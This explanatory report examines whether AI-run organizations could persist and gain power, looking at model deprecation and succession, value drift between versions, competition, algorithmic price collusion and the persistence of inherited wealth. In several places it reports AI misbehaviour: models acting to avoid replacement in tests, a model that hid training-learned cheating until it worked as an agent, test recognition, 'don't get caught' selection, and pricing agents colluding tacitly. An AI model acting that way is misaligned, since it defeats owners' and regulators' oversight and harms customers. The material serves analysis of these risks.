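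Simulations could speed up part of the test, because simulated years can pass much faster than real ones. Researchers could have an AI run a business for a simulated century and check whether its records became confused or its rules piled up. But they would have to invent that century's new technologies, competitors and laws, and real ones might require changes that the invented ones didn't.

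## Replacing the model that runs an organization

A company that ran on a leading AI model of 2025 would have to replace the model within one to two years, because developers retire old models. This replacement, called version succession, might amount to the company's death, a change of leader or routine maintenance. The argument that AI-run organizations could last indefinitely depends on succession being close to maintenance, because it happens so often.

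### How long models stay available

The table combines Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with OpenAI's published schedule. It covers access through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the models. It counts time from the date in each version's name. The OpenAI dates were still in the future in early December 2026.

| Model | Date of version | End of access | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
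| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
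| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |

Models can disappear from consumer products much sooner. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. That was less than four months after the date of the model's API version.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, although its schedule shows only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks.

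Large companies change their chief executive about once a decade, so even if each change added 5 percentage points to the chance that a company ends, the yearly risk would rise by only about half a point. If a company replaced its model every 16 months and each replacement added the same 5 points, the yearly risk would rise by 3.75 points, nearly two-thirds of the 5.8 percent hazard estimated for listed companies. Each replacement could add only about 0.7 points if the yearly risk were to rise no more than it does with human succession.

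### Whether a new model makes a new organization

Replacing the model does not legally end the company, because the company is a legal person and holds the property, contracts and debts itself. For anyone worried about lasting power, it matters more whether the new model uses those resources for the same goals and with the same skill.

A company that installs new weights but keeps its records and instructions is like one that appoints a chief executive who has read every file by the first morning. *EigenBench* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much the instructions preserve. It combined five models with five sets of instructions, which asked for a neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic or corporate outlook, and scored the values each combination displayed. The instructions explained 79 percent of the variance in the scores and the model 21 percent, so the typical difference between models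 was about half as large as the typical difference between sets of instructions (√(21/79) ≈ 0.52). But these instructions differed sharply, and the model would probably have explained a larger share if they had been milder. If a company keeps its instructions unchanged, any shift in values would also come entirely from the new model.

If the company instead kept the same weights but lost its records, the model would have the same tendencies but no record of who its customers were, what it had promised them or why it had adopted a policy. Andon Labs' shop and café had mild versions of this problem when Luna forgot a policy it had written and Mona lost track of old orders. The company would still own its property, but it might go bankrupt before it could rebuild the lost information. Keeping perfect copies of the model does not prevent this loss, which is probably more dangerous to a working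 business than a change of weights.

Switching to another developer's model is more like hiring an outsider. The records and instructions can move across as text, but the new model may interpret them differently. *EigenBench* measured something close to this, since its five models came from five developers. The company would also lose any fine-tuning, the further training it had given the old model on its own examples. A company can lose fine-tuning without changing developers too. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they are based on, and from January 2027 it will no longer let customers create new ones through its self-service platform.

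Replacing a model with a newer version while keeping the company's records intact is therefore closest to a change of leader. It counts as maintenance only if the old and new models behave alike in every situation where a difference would matter to the company.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

ChatGPT users have disagreed over whether a newer model can replace an older one. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users were attached to GPT-4o's manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others whose working routines broke because of the switch. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

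OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The share among people who could choose GPT-4o was presumably higher, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it, according to Small (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes attempts to recreate it.

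Critics called GPT-4o dangerously sycophantic, and several wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI mention the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held long conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 while posing as a vulnerable user. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. It may therefore have been hard to remove the behaviour critics objected to without also removing some of what users wanted to keep.

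Tessera and Janus (2025) argue in *On Deprecations* that retiring language models is wrong because it is at least partly irreversible and closes off options too early. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, partly addresses this objection. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences, but it did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons included research, users' attachment to models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

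A company can preserve a model without letting customers use it. The cost of offering old models grows roughly in proportion to their number, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3, keeping it available to paying users after its retirement and to developers on request. Businesses that run on other models cannot count on the same treatment, and Anthropic's promise to keep the weights depends on Anthropic's survival.

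### How far dispositions carry over

A model's stable tendencies, or dispositions, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction, can change a good deal between versions. *The Moving Target* tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five measures of trustworthiness. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would explain. The study recommends measuring each new release again instead of relying on its predecessor's scores.

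Newer versions are not always better. In *DelusionEval* (2026), the prevalence of delusional behaviour rose from 32.3 percent in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6 percent in GPT-5.4. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub said that Claude 3 Opus, by then more than a year and a half old, was probably their favourite model for alignment. This is one researcher's opinion, but evhub knew the newer models well.

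Some model families change more between versions than others. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found notable changes in ChatGPT's personality between versions, even though those versions were released closer together than the versions it compared in other families. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the values of later and larger Qwen models were more tightly clustered than those of earlier and smaller ones. A company might therefore get more consistent decisions from a newer model, but consistency would not help if the model's values had moved away from the company's goals.

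A successor given the same alignment training, which aims to shape a model's goals and conduct, may not behave like the old model. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that such training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts, but a company needs its model to behave predictably in situations nobody foresaw.

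Some training methods generalize better than others. *Teaching Claude Why*, a May 2026 study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a quite different test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. A company that trained a new model only to imitate its predecessor's past decisions might likewise find that the two matched only on familiar cases.

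Ordinary tests can also miss a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice and varied how much of the advice was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. A company could approve a new model with reasoning on, turn reasoning off to save money, and get different behaviour. Kaplan caused the drift deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary upgrade would produce it.

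### The upgrade dilemma

An AI-run company can preserve its goals by keeping the same model, but it will fall behind its rivals unless it upgrades, and upgrading may change its goals. Suppose each year's new model lets a company do the same work for 20 percent less. A company that skipped three upgrades would have nearly twice its rivals' costs.

The risk to a company's goals also accumulates. A company that upgraded its model every 16 months would make 75 upgrades in a century. If each upgrade had an independent 1 percent chance of changing the company's goals in an important way, the company would have a 47 percent chance of completing the century without such a change. At 5 percent per upgrade, the chance would be about 2 percent. Storing the original goals without error does not remove this risk, because each new model has to interpret them.

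Value drift can happen even if every upgrade passes inspection. If a company accepts any successor that scores within 3 percentage points of its predecessor on some test, ten upgrades could move the score by 30 points. To catch this, the company would have to compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor.

The dilemma would be much easier to resolve if a company could move its goals from one model to the next unchanged. In the paper that Forethought republished, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that future AI systems might keep their goals separate from the rest of their thinking, for example as an explicit formula. But they point out that human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If AI values are too, there may be no separate part to transfer.

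A company could instead use a newer model for the work and keep the old one to judge whether the new model behaves differently. The old model might not understand everything its successor did, but Kaplan argues that a less capable judge can still detect drift, because its biases cancel out when it rates behaviour before and after a change. The method fails if the whole change lies in the judge's blind spots, and a much more capable model could have many abilities that the old one can't assess.

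### Testing a successor before it takes over

A board choosing a human chief executive has to rely on interviews and results from other jobs. Owners replacing an AI model can give the old and new models the same work and compare their decisions before switching. OpenAI recommends running representative requests through both and comparing the outputs, speed and cost. The old model can also keep running while the new one learns the business, which should avoid some of the costs of a human handover.

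These tests are less reliable for managers than for chatbots. Kaplan describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model had learned to cheat during training. Further safety training made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks as an agent, which is how a company would use it. Models can also often recognize a test and may behave differently in one. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Models in tests have sometimes acted to avoid replacement, so owners have reason not to let the model in charge choose its own successor.

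When a human chief executive leaves, most of the other managers and staff stay, and they may notice the successor's mistakes. If one model fills every post in an AI-run company, a single upgrade changes them all at once. For instance, a fault that makes the new model too generous to suppliers could appear in every department, including the one that audits the others.

The company could upgrade one department at a time. With twelve departments and one upgrade a month, the process would take a year, about as long as some Claude models have remained available. If the company waited for a 60-day retirement notice, it would have to upgrade a department every five days. Running two generations of models at once would preserve some independent checks, but only while the old model was still available.

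### Depending on an outside developer

A company that rents its model has limited control over when it must replace it. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date, so a company run entirely by that model would stop making decisions unless it had a replacement ready. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, but it does not promise this to everyone.

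A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API name twice, two months apart, and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. Their sample was small, but a company could switch to a new version without knowing it. Specifying a dated version of the model reduces this risk until the developer retires that version.

Open weights, which anyone can download, give a company much more control. It can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, because no developer can take the copy back. It can return to the original version after a bad upgrade, or consult that version about a disputed decision decades later. It can also examine the model's internal activity, which in Kaplan's experiment revealed drift that didn't show in Qwen's answers. The company would have to pay for its own computers and maintain software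 that could still run the old model. Competition from rivals with better models could still make the old one too expensive to keep.

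## Competition among AI-run organizations and human influence

Competition can remove any particular AI-run company without returning its influence to people. In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 companies all start with human managers. Each year 7 percent of companies close, regardless of who runs them, and a new AI-run company replaces each one.

| Years from the start | Companies with human managers | AI-run companies | AI-run companies that close in the following year |
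|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 484 | 516 | 36 |
| 20 | 234 | 766 | 54 |
| 50 | 27 | 973 | 68 |

In this model, AI-run companies close at the same rate as the others, and half of any group of them are gone within ten years. Faster turnover would only speed up the shift to AI-run companies. If 14 percent of companies closed each year, 221 would still have human managers after ten years instead of 484. The long-run result depends on who runs the new companies. If people ran a fifth of them, the human-run share would settle at a fifth, whatever the closure rate.

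The assumption that every new company is AI-run is extreme, though *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to it. In the story, companies that are slow to automate can't match their rivals' prices, and many go out of business in the late 2030s. By 2041 a clear majority of new companies are AI-run.

The model counts only managers, though. People can also influence a company as its customers or owners, or by voting for the governments that regulate it.

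### How competition could help people

A company that sells to people has to offer something they want at a price they will pay. AI could make those customers harder to exploit. Chatterji and colleagues point out that an AI shopping assistant would never tire of looking for bargains. If buyers can compare prices more easily, sellers' profit margins may shrink.

Competition also eases the problem that Patel expects between AI executives and their shareholders. A shareholder who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still see that its company earned 4 percent on its assets while similar companies earned 9 percent. Rivals have a reason to expose a company's failures, for instance by advertising that its products are unsafe.

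Customers can discipline companies only if they have money to spend, and most people get most of their money from wages. In a hypothetical economy of 100 people that produces $10 million a year, $6 million goes to wages, or $60,000 per person. The remaining $4 million goes to the ten people who own all the capital. The 90 who own no capital receive 54 percent of all income, so companies have good reason to serve them.

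If AI doubled output to $20 million and eliminated wages, the ten owners would receive everything. Companies would still compete for human customers, but only the owners would have income to spend. If the government taxed the owners at 30 percent and shared the money equally, everyone would get $60,000. The other 90 people would be no poorer than before, but their share of income would have halved to 27 percent, and they would depend on the government to keep the tax.

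### Companies that mainly serve one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about how competition could gradually exclude people. Software companies develop an AI assistant that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it heavily make decisions faster, and the rest fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mainly with one another. Within a few years, they have replaced nearly all their workers, and this "production web" no longer needs anything from companies outside it.

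At first people benefit from very cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that the companies are doing harm. Countries with loose rules attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. By the time people realize that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

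Critch tells the story in several versions. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate instead of being bypassed. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives each of them. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and someone else can take the lead. Similarly, closing one company in the production web, or making its AI more obedient, would not change the pressure on the others.

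How strongly competition pushes companies to abandon people depends on how much it costs to keep serving them. Suppose an automated company can grow by 10 percent a year if it reinvests everything. A rival that pays a fifth of its gains to people grows by 8 percent, and after 50 years the first company is 2.5 times as large. If the rival pays out only 1 percent of its gains, the first company is less than 5 percent larger after 50 years, so competition would put very little pressure on companies to abandon people.

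Critch also assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque and only loosely resemble what their owners wanted. A company that stayed faithful to its shareholders could automate just as fully, grow nearly as fast and still pay them in the end. So the disaster requires both competition and a failure of control.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains how competition might cause that failure. A company's overseers check an AI's work carefully at first, but after months without a serious mistake they stop checking to save money. They then give the AI vaguer goals, and perhaps control of bank accounts and hiring. Companies that refuse to do this lose to competitors that do.

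Hendrycks argues that natural selection will then shape the AI systems themselves. They can meet the conditions for selection because companies use different systems, base new ones on old ones and copy whatever works. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so it will sometimes make more money, and companies will copy it more often. Hendrycks calls such systems selfish, meaning only that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to.

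Selection of this kind can continue even if companies never die. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, whose Internet Explorer lost to Google's Chrome. Microsoft survived by adopting the technology behind Chrome for its current browser. AI-run companies could similarly outlast the AI systems they started with and converge on whichever kind of system spreads best.

But selection favours lawbreaking only when the benefit to a company outweighs the risk of punishment. If cheating raises a company's growth by 3 percent a year but brings a 5 percent yearly chance that a regulator closes the company, companies that cheat will become rarer. Hendrycks accepts that regulation and cooperation could counteract selection. It is less clear whether governments would still want to regulate on behalf of people whose work they no longer need.

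### Why governments might need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human participation. People have direct means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have indirect influence because companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Workers can strike, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI does all this work, people lose their indirect influence, and their direct means of control may become much less effective.

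Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. A movement that left its members unable to work or raise children used to be at a disadvantage. If AI systems produce most goods and most of what people read and watch, ideas that harm people could spread without that check. Losses of human influence in one area can also worsen losses in another, for example when companies spend their profits lobbying for laws that make them even richer.

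Oil-funded states offer a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that taxes AI instead of wages to oil states such as Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela, which have less need of their citizens' labour. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in government. The paper's claim that most citizens of such oil states live in abject poverty is false for both countries. The comparison therefore suggests that people could remain comfortable after losing their influence. It also supports the paper's proposal to tax AI use early, while governments still have a reason to listen to voters.

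In a 2024 post, *my motivation and theory of change for working in ai*, Critch estimates a 35 percent chance that humanity loses control of an early AGI and dies out, and a further 50 percent chance that it survives that stage but dies out as industries stop serving people. These are personal judgements that he doesn't derive from data. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to accept the change willingly and gain power by doing so. He proposes protecting industries that exist to serve humans, such as healthcare, farming and education. One commenter asked how people could maintain that protection without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they would have to keep some power over machines, and he sees healthcare as one area where they still have it.

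### The reply that people would still own everything

The fullest reply to Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes that accepts that human wages may disappear but denies that human income would. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, companies could keep copying them until their wages barely covered the cost of computing. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. People with money would still influence culture through what they watch and buy.

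On this view, a small number of people will probably become extremely powerful. According to the notes, it is unclear why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they all lost control, when they could ask a truthful AI where events were heading. By the notes' estimate, everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. In the notes' view, a gradual problem also leaves time to respond.

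This is a good answer to the claim that competition alone would disempower everyone, but it is much less reassuring for someone who owns no shares, as the notes acknowledge. The notes also describe how even owners could lose out. AI systems might be slightly misaligned without seeking power, and people might gradually accept that the systems keep some resources for their own purposes. People who objected would use AI less and so control less of the economy.

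Other writers rely on politics to preserve human influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a proposal to give AI agents their own corporate form, and responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. But voting gives people little influence if nobody enforces the laws they choose, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would stay responsive. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) suggests that AI could help small investors, who rarely vote their shares, take a more active part in company decisions, but this would help only people who own shares.

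*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Progress needs years of investment and political permission, and a financial crisis or a hostile government could interrupt either. An interruption would give people time to respond, but it would not guarantee that they did.

### Whether competition would last

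Coase's theory, described earlier, gives a reason to expect fewer and larger companies if AI makes them cheaper to manage. Suppose a market deal costs $10 to arrange, and managing a company's nth task costs n cents. The company will do 1,000 tasks itself and buy the rest. If AI cuts management costs by 90 percent, the company will grow to 10,000 tasks.

But AI agents could also find suppliers, negotiate prices and draft contracts. If they also cut the cost of market deals by 90 percent, the company would go back to 1,000 tasks. Coase's theory therefore predicts giant companies only if AI reduces internal costs more than market costs. Chatterji and colleagues add that companies have often avoided outsourcing for fear of revealing their secrets. If AI could work out those secrets anyway, companies would have less reason to keep the work in-house.

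Very large companies also risk losing the outside test that profits and losses provide. Gwern notes that companies such as Walmart and Uber already plan internally on an enormous scale, so an AI planner may be able to handle that scale too. But a company that makes its own chips can compare its costs with an independent supplier's price only while such a supplier exists. If it buys every supplier, it may become inefficient without noticing.

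Competition might also last in some markets and not in others. Chatterji and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, consider what happens if a few companies control the most advanced AI. Those companies could charge business customers more, which would reduce the customers' profits. For example, an online shop might make $30 on each order after paying $10 for AI. If the AI supplier raised its charge to $35, the shop would make only $5. Thousands of such shops could open and close each year while most of the profit went to the same few suppliers. Open-weight models would limit this, since a shop could switch to one if the price rose too far.

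In the fictional story *Looking back from 2041*, the largest companies have the most data on good management and use it to start new firms, until regulators break up the resulting conglomerates. These break-ups usually reduce efficiency less than they would have in the human era. The story illustrates how much the survival of competition could depend on governments.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

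Companies can remain separate and still stop competing on price. Economists began to worry around 2015 that pricing programs might learn to keep prices high without an agreement between their owners, according to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026). The best-known experiment is a 2020 simulation by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two sellers used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the highest reward over time. The programs could see each other's previous prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them to collude.

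Each unit cost 1 to produce. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by

Δ = (π − πₙ) / (πₘ − πₙ),

where π is a seller's average profit, πₙ is its profit under competition (0.223 here) and πₘ is its profit at the monopoly price (0.337). Across most settings Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9, so profits were roughly 36 to 46 percent above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. This made undercutting unprofitable.

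The programs needed a huge number of practice rounds, which limits what they reveal about real markets. Language models need far fewer. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses a study by Fish and colleagues, who say they were the first to test whether language-model pricing agents collude by themselves. In their main experiment, two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximize long-run profit and a record of past results. Prices rose above the competitive level, and small changes to the instructions' wording affected how far. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment in which simulated companies run by language models divided several product markets between themselves without communicating.

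Collusion may be harder between companies that differ. Imagine two sellers that each earn $10 a week under competition and $15 at a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns $22 for one week, after which both go back to $10. If a seller values next week's dollar at δ of this week's, keeping the price high pays only if

15 / (1 − δ) ≥ 22 + 10δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 0.58.

Two patient sellers can keep the price high, but a seller with a δ of 0.5 will undercut the other. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also finds that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, and notes that most earlier experiments used identical or nearly identical agents. In the vending machine simulation described earlier, one of three different models soon undercut the minimum price it had proposed. Collusion is therefore a greater danger if most companies rent the same model.

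High prices would move money from customers to owners, and customers would lose much of the protection that competition is supposed to give them. Regulators might also struggle to respond, because American antitrust law mostly targets agreements between rivals, and these agents never made one.

### Evidence that would distinguish the two outcomes

Rapid turnover among AI-run companies would be compatible with either outcome, so researchers would need to measure people's influence more directly.

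| What to measure | If competition returns influence to people | If influence only moves between AI-run organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Who buys AI-run companies' output | Households remain the main final buyers | Companies increasingly produce for one another |
| Households' share of income after tax | Holds up for most households | Falls for most, and eventually for owners too |
| New companies with human managers | Some displace AI-run ones | Almost none do |
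| Orders from owners or regulators that reduce profit | Companies obey and survive | Companies evade them, or obey and lose to rivals that don't |

Kulveit and colleagues recommend reporting AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of human labour and ordinary capital. They also recommend tracking how many major decisions AI systems make in companies and governments. These figures would measure how much work people had delegated, but not whether they could still reverse the decisions AI systems made.

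Sales between companies can also mislead temporarily. During a construction boom, companies buy large amounts of steel and machinery from one another, even if they will eventually use them to make things for people. Researchers would have to check whether households' share recovered after the boom.

Owners could test their power to reverse decisions while AI-run companies are still small. They could require a random selection of these companies to get human approval for every major decision, and compare their growth with that of the rest. If the companies that needed approval were slower but kept their customers, people could keep some control despite competition. If they quickly failed, owners would learn that they could keep human approval only if their rivals had to keep it too.

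## Owners who outlast their firms

A company can end without reducing its owners' power. In an acquisition, the buyer pays the owners, and those with many investments often own part of the buyer too. Companies can therefore turn over quickly while the people and funds that own them change very little.

### An investor who owns every company

Suppose an investor owns a tenth of each of 100 companies worth $100 million apiece, so her stake is worth $1 billion. Each year 7 percent of the companies exit, more of them through sales than failures, as with real listed companies. In the first year, other companies in the group buy five, and two fail completely. The buyers pay her $50 million in cash for her shares in the five. Her shares in the buyers keep their value, because each buyer has swapped cash for a business worth the same amount. The sales cost her nothing, while the failures cost her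 $20 million, or 2 percent of her wealth.

After ten years at these rates, fewer than half of the original companies are left. If the survivors return 5 percent a year and she reinvests everything, her wealth has grown by a third. Someone with a whole fortune in one of these companies would have a two in seven chance of losing it when the company ended.

New companies threaten this investor more than failures do. If newcomers she doesn't own take 3 percent of her companies' remaining market share each year, her share of the industry falls from 10 to 7.4 percent in ten years. She can buy shares in the newcomers, but by then their founders may have made most of the gains.

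### Why diversification matters

Most companies are poor investments, and a few are extremely good ones. Bessembinder (2026) found in *One Hundred Years in the U.S. Stock Markets* that 29,081 listed firms together created $91 trillion more wealth for shareholders between 1926 and 2025 than Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, would have. Half of that came from 46 firms. About 59 percent of firms left their shareholders worse off than Treasury bills would have, and the median stock lost 6.9 percent over its whole time on the market.

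An investor who picked 100 of these firms at random would have had only about a 15 percent chance of owning any of the 46, while one who held the whole market would have owned them all. With dividends reinvested, one dollar spread across the market in 1926 grew to about $15,000 by the end of 2025, before inflation and tax.

Other countries show the same pattern. *Do stocks outperform Treasury bills?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that 2.4 percent of firms worldwide created all the net stock market wealth between 1991 and 2020. Wealth creation also seems to have become more concentrated in the United States, where 13 firms accounted for half of the wealth created after 2016. A diversified owner needs access to successful firms before most of their growth is over, but doesn't need to predict which firms will succeed.

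### Rich families in England and Florence

Researchers usually measure the persistence of wealth across generations with an elasticity. If the elasticity between parents and children is 0.5, a family with 100 times the typical wealth can expect its children to have about 10 times the typical wealth (100^0.5) and its grandchildren about three times the typical wealth.

Clark and Cummins, in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012*, studied the wealth at death of 21,618 people with rare surnames. They found an elasticity between 0.43 and 0.50 when they compared individual fathers with their children, and about 0.75 when they compared the average wealth of surname groups. Over several generations, these figures imply very different amounts of persistence in wealth.

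| Generations after a fortune of 100 times the typical wealth | Elasticity of 0.45 | Elasticity of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 times | 31.6 times |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 7.0 times |
| 5 | 1.1 times | 3.0 times |

Clark and Cummins explain the gap by treating a person's wealth as the sum of underlying social status, which children largely inherit, and luck, which they don't. Averaging over a surname cancels most of the luck. If b is the persistence of status and θ is the part of the variation in wealth that reflects status, the elasticity between people n generations apart should be

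βₙ = θ × bⁿ.

With b = 0.75 and θ = 0.6, the model predicts 0.45 for children and 0.34 for grandchildren. Squaring the figure for children would give only 0.20 for grandchildren. Clark and Cummins report that their data fit the model's predictions.

Critics doubt that surname averages describe ordinary families. Raj Chetty and colleagues argue that studies of distinctive surnames measure how fast racial or ethnic groups converge, which can be much slower than convergence between individuals (cited in Barone and Mocetti, 2021, *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*).

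Barone and Mocetti looked for persistence in families' wealth and earnings over nearly six centuries. They matched surnames in Florence's 1427 tax census, which covered about 10,000 families, with those in the city's 2011 tax records. This gave them about 800 surnames and 52,000 living taxpayers. People whose surname put their ancestors at the 90th percentile of wealth in 1427 had about 12 percent more property wealth in 2011 than those whose ancestors were at the 10th percentile. The difference for earnings was 5 percent.

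The wealth elasticity over the whole period was only 0.02 to 0.03, but it is surprising that any effect remained. If a generation lasts 30 years and its wealth depends only on that of the previous generation, the elasticity per generation must have been about 0.83, even higher than in the English surname data. Barone and Mocetti also found evidence that mobility was much lower in the fifteenth century than it is now, which would explain part of this persistence.

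Sharing a surname does not prove descent, so some of the 2011 taxpayers are probably unrelated to the families of 1427. When Barone and Mocetti reassigned the surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1 percent of the trials produced an effect as large as the real one. They could not completely rule out bias from families that died out or moved away. A 12 percent advantage in property wealth also falls far short of lasting power.

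### The decline of great American fortunes

The very richest families lose their position much faster. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) tracks the Forbes 400, a list of the wealthiest Americans that began in 1982. Of the 297 families on the first list, 69 were still there in 2014. If they left at a constant rate, about 4.6 percent dropped off each year, not much lower than the 5.8 percent of listed companies that exit each year.

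Arnott and colleagues also examined the ten richest families of 1918, 1930, 1957 and 1968. Relative to the country's income per person, these fortunes halved every 8 to 13 years. In 1918 the Rockefellers had nearly two million times the income per person. The one Rockefeller still on the list in 2014 had 51,000 times that year's income per person. When 120 of Cornelius Vanderbilt's descendants held a reunion in 1973, none was a millionaire.

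They list ten reasons why fortunes shrink, including spending, taxes, charitable gifts, fees, bad investments and division among heirs. They calculate that if each cost 1 percent a year, a family earning 5 percent would lose 5 percent a year overall, and its wealth would halve every 14 years. The 1 percent is an assumption, however, and two of the ten reasons shouldn't be counted. One is low returns, because the calculation already assumes a 5 percent return. The other is that people want more as living standards rise, which reduces wealth only if they spend more, and spending is already on the list. Without these two, wealth would halve about every 23 years.

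A family can also fall off the Forbes 400 and still be rich. The wealth needed to join rose eightfold after inflation between 1982 and 2014, to about $1.5 billion. Arnott and colleagues think the average fortune on the first list most likely grew about sixfold, though they stopped following families that left. Income per person grew less than fourfold. On these figures, the average rich family of 1982 pulled further ahead of the average American while newer fortunes overtook it.

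Zheng (2021) also found that newly rich households accounted for about half of the rise in the top US wealth shares between 1982 and 2018 when measured over short periods, and for more than 80 percent when measured over longer ones.

But the richest families have become harder to displace. *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400* (Fernholz and Hagler, 2024) reports that the correlation between a family's rank and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and that fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. Some of this may reflect better record-keeping at *Forbes*, or more deaths among listed people in the earlier years. Market-leading companies have also become harder to displace since about 2000.

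Nekoei and Seim (2023), in *How Do Inheritances Shape Wealth Inequality?*, found that the average Swedish heir used up an inheritance within a decade, while wealthy heirs kept theirs intact. The difference came from the higher returns wealthy heirs earned on what they inherited, not from how much they spent or worked.

### The return on capital and economic growth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inherited wealth tends to outgrow the economy. He compared r, the yearly return on capital, with g, the economy's growth rate. If c is the share of a fortune that goes on spending, taxes and gifts each year, the fortune grows relative to national income at a rate of roughly

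r − g − c.

With r at 5 percent, g at 1.5 percent and c at 2 percent, a fortune grows 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the economy and doubles its relative size in about 46 years. If two heirs divide it every 30 years, however, division reduces each heir's share by an average of 2.3 percent a year, and each share slowly shrinks relative to national income. The family's combined wealth still grows faster than the economy, so its power depends on whether the heirs act together.

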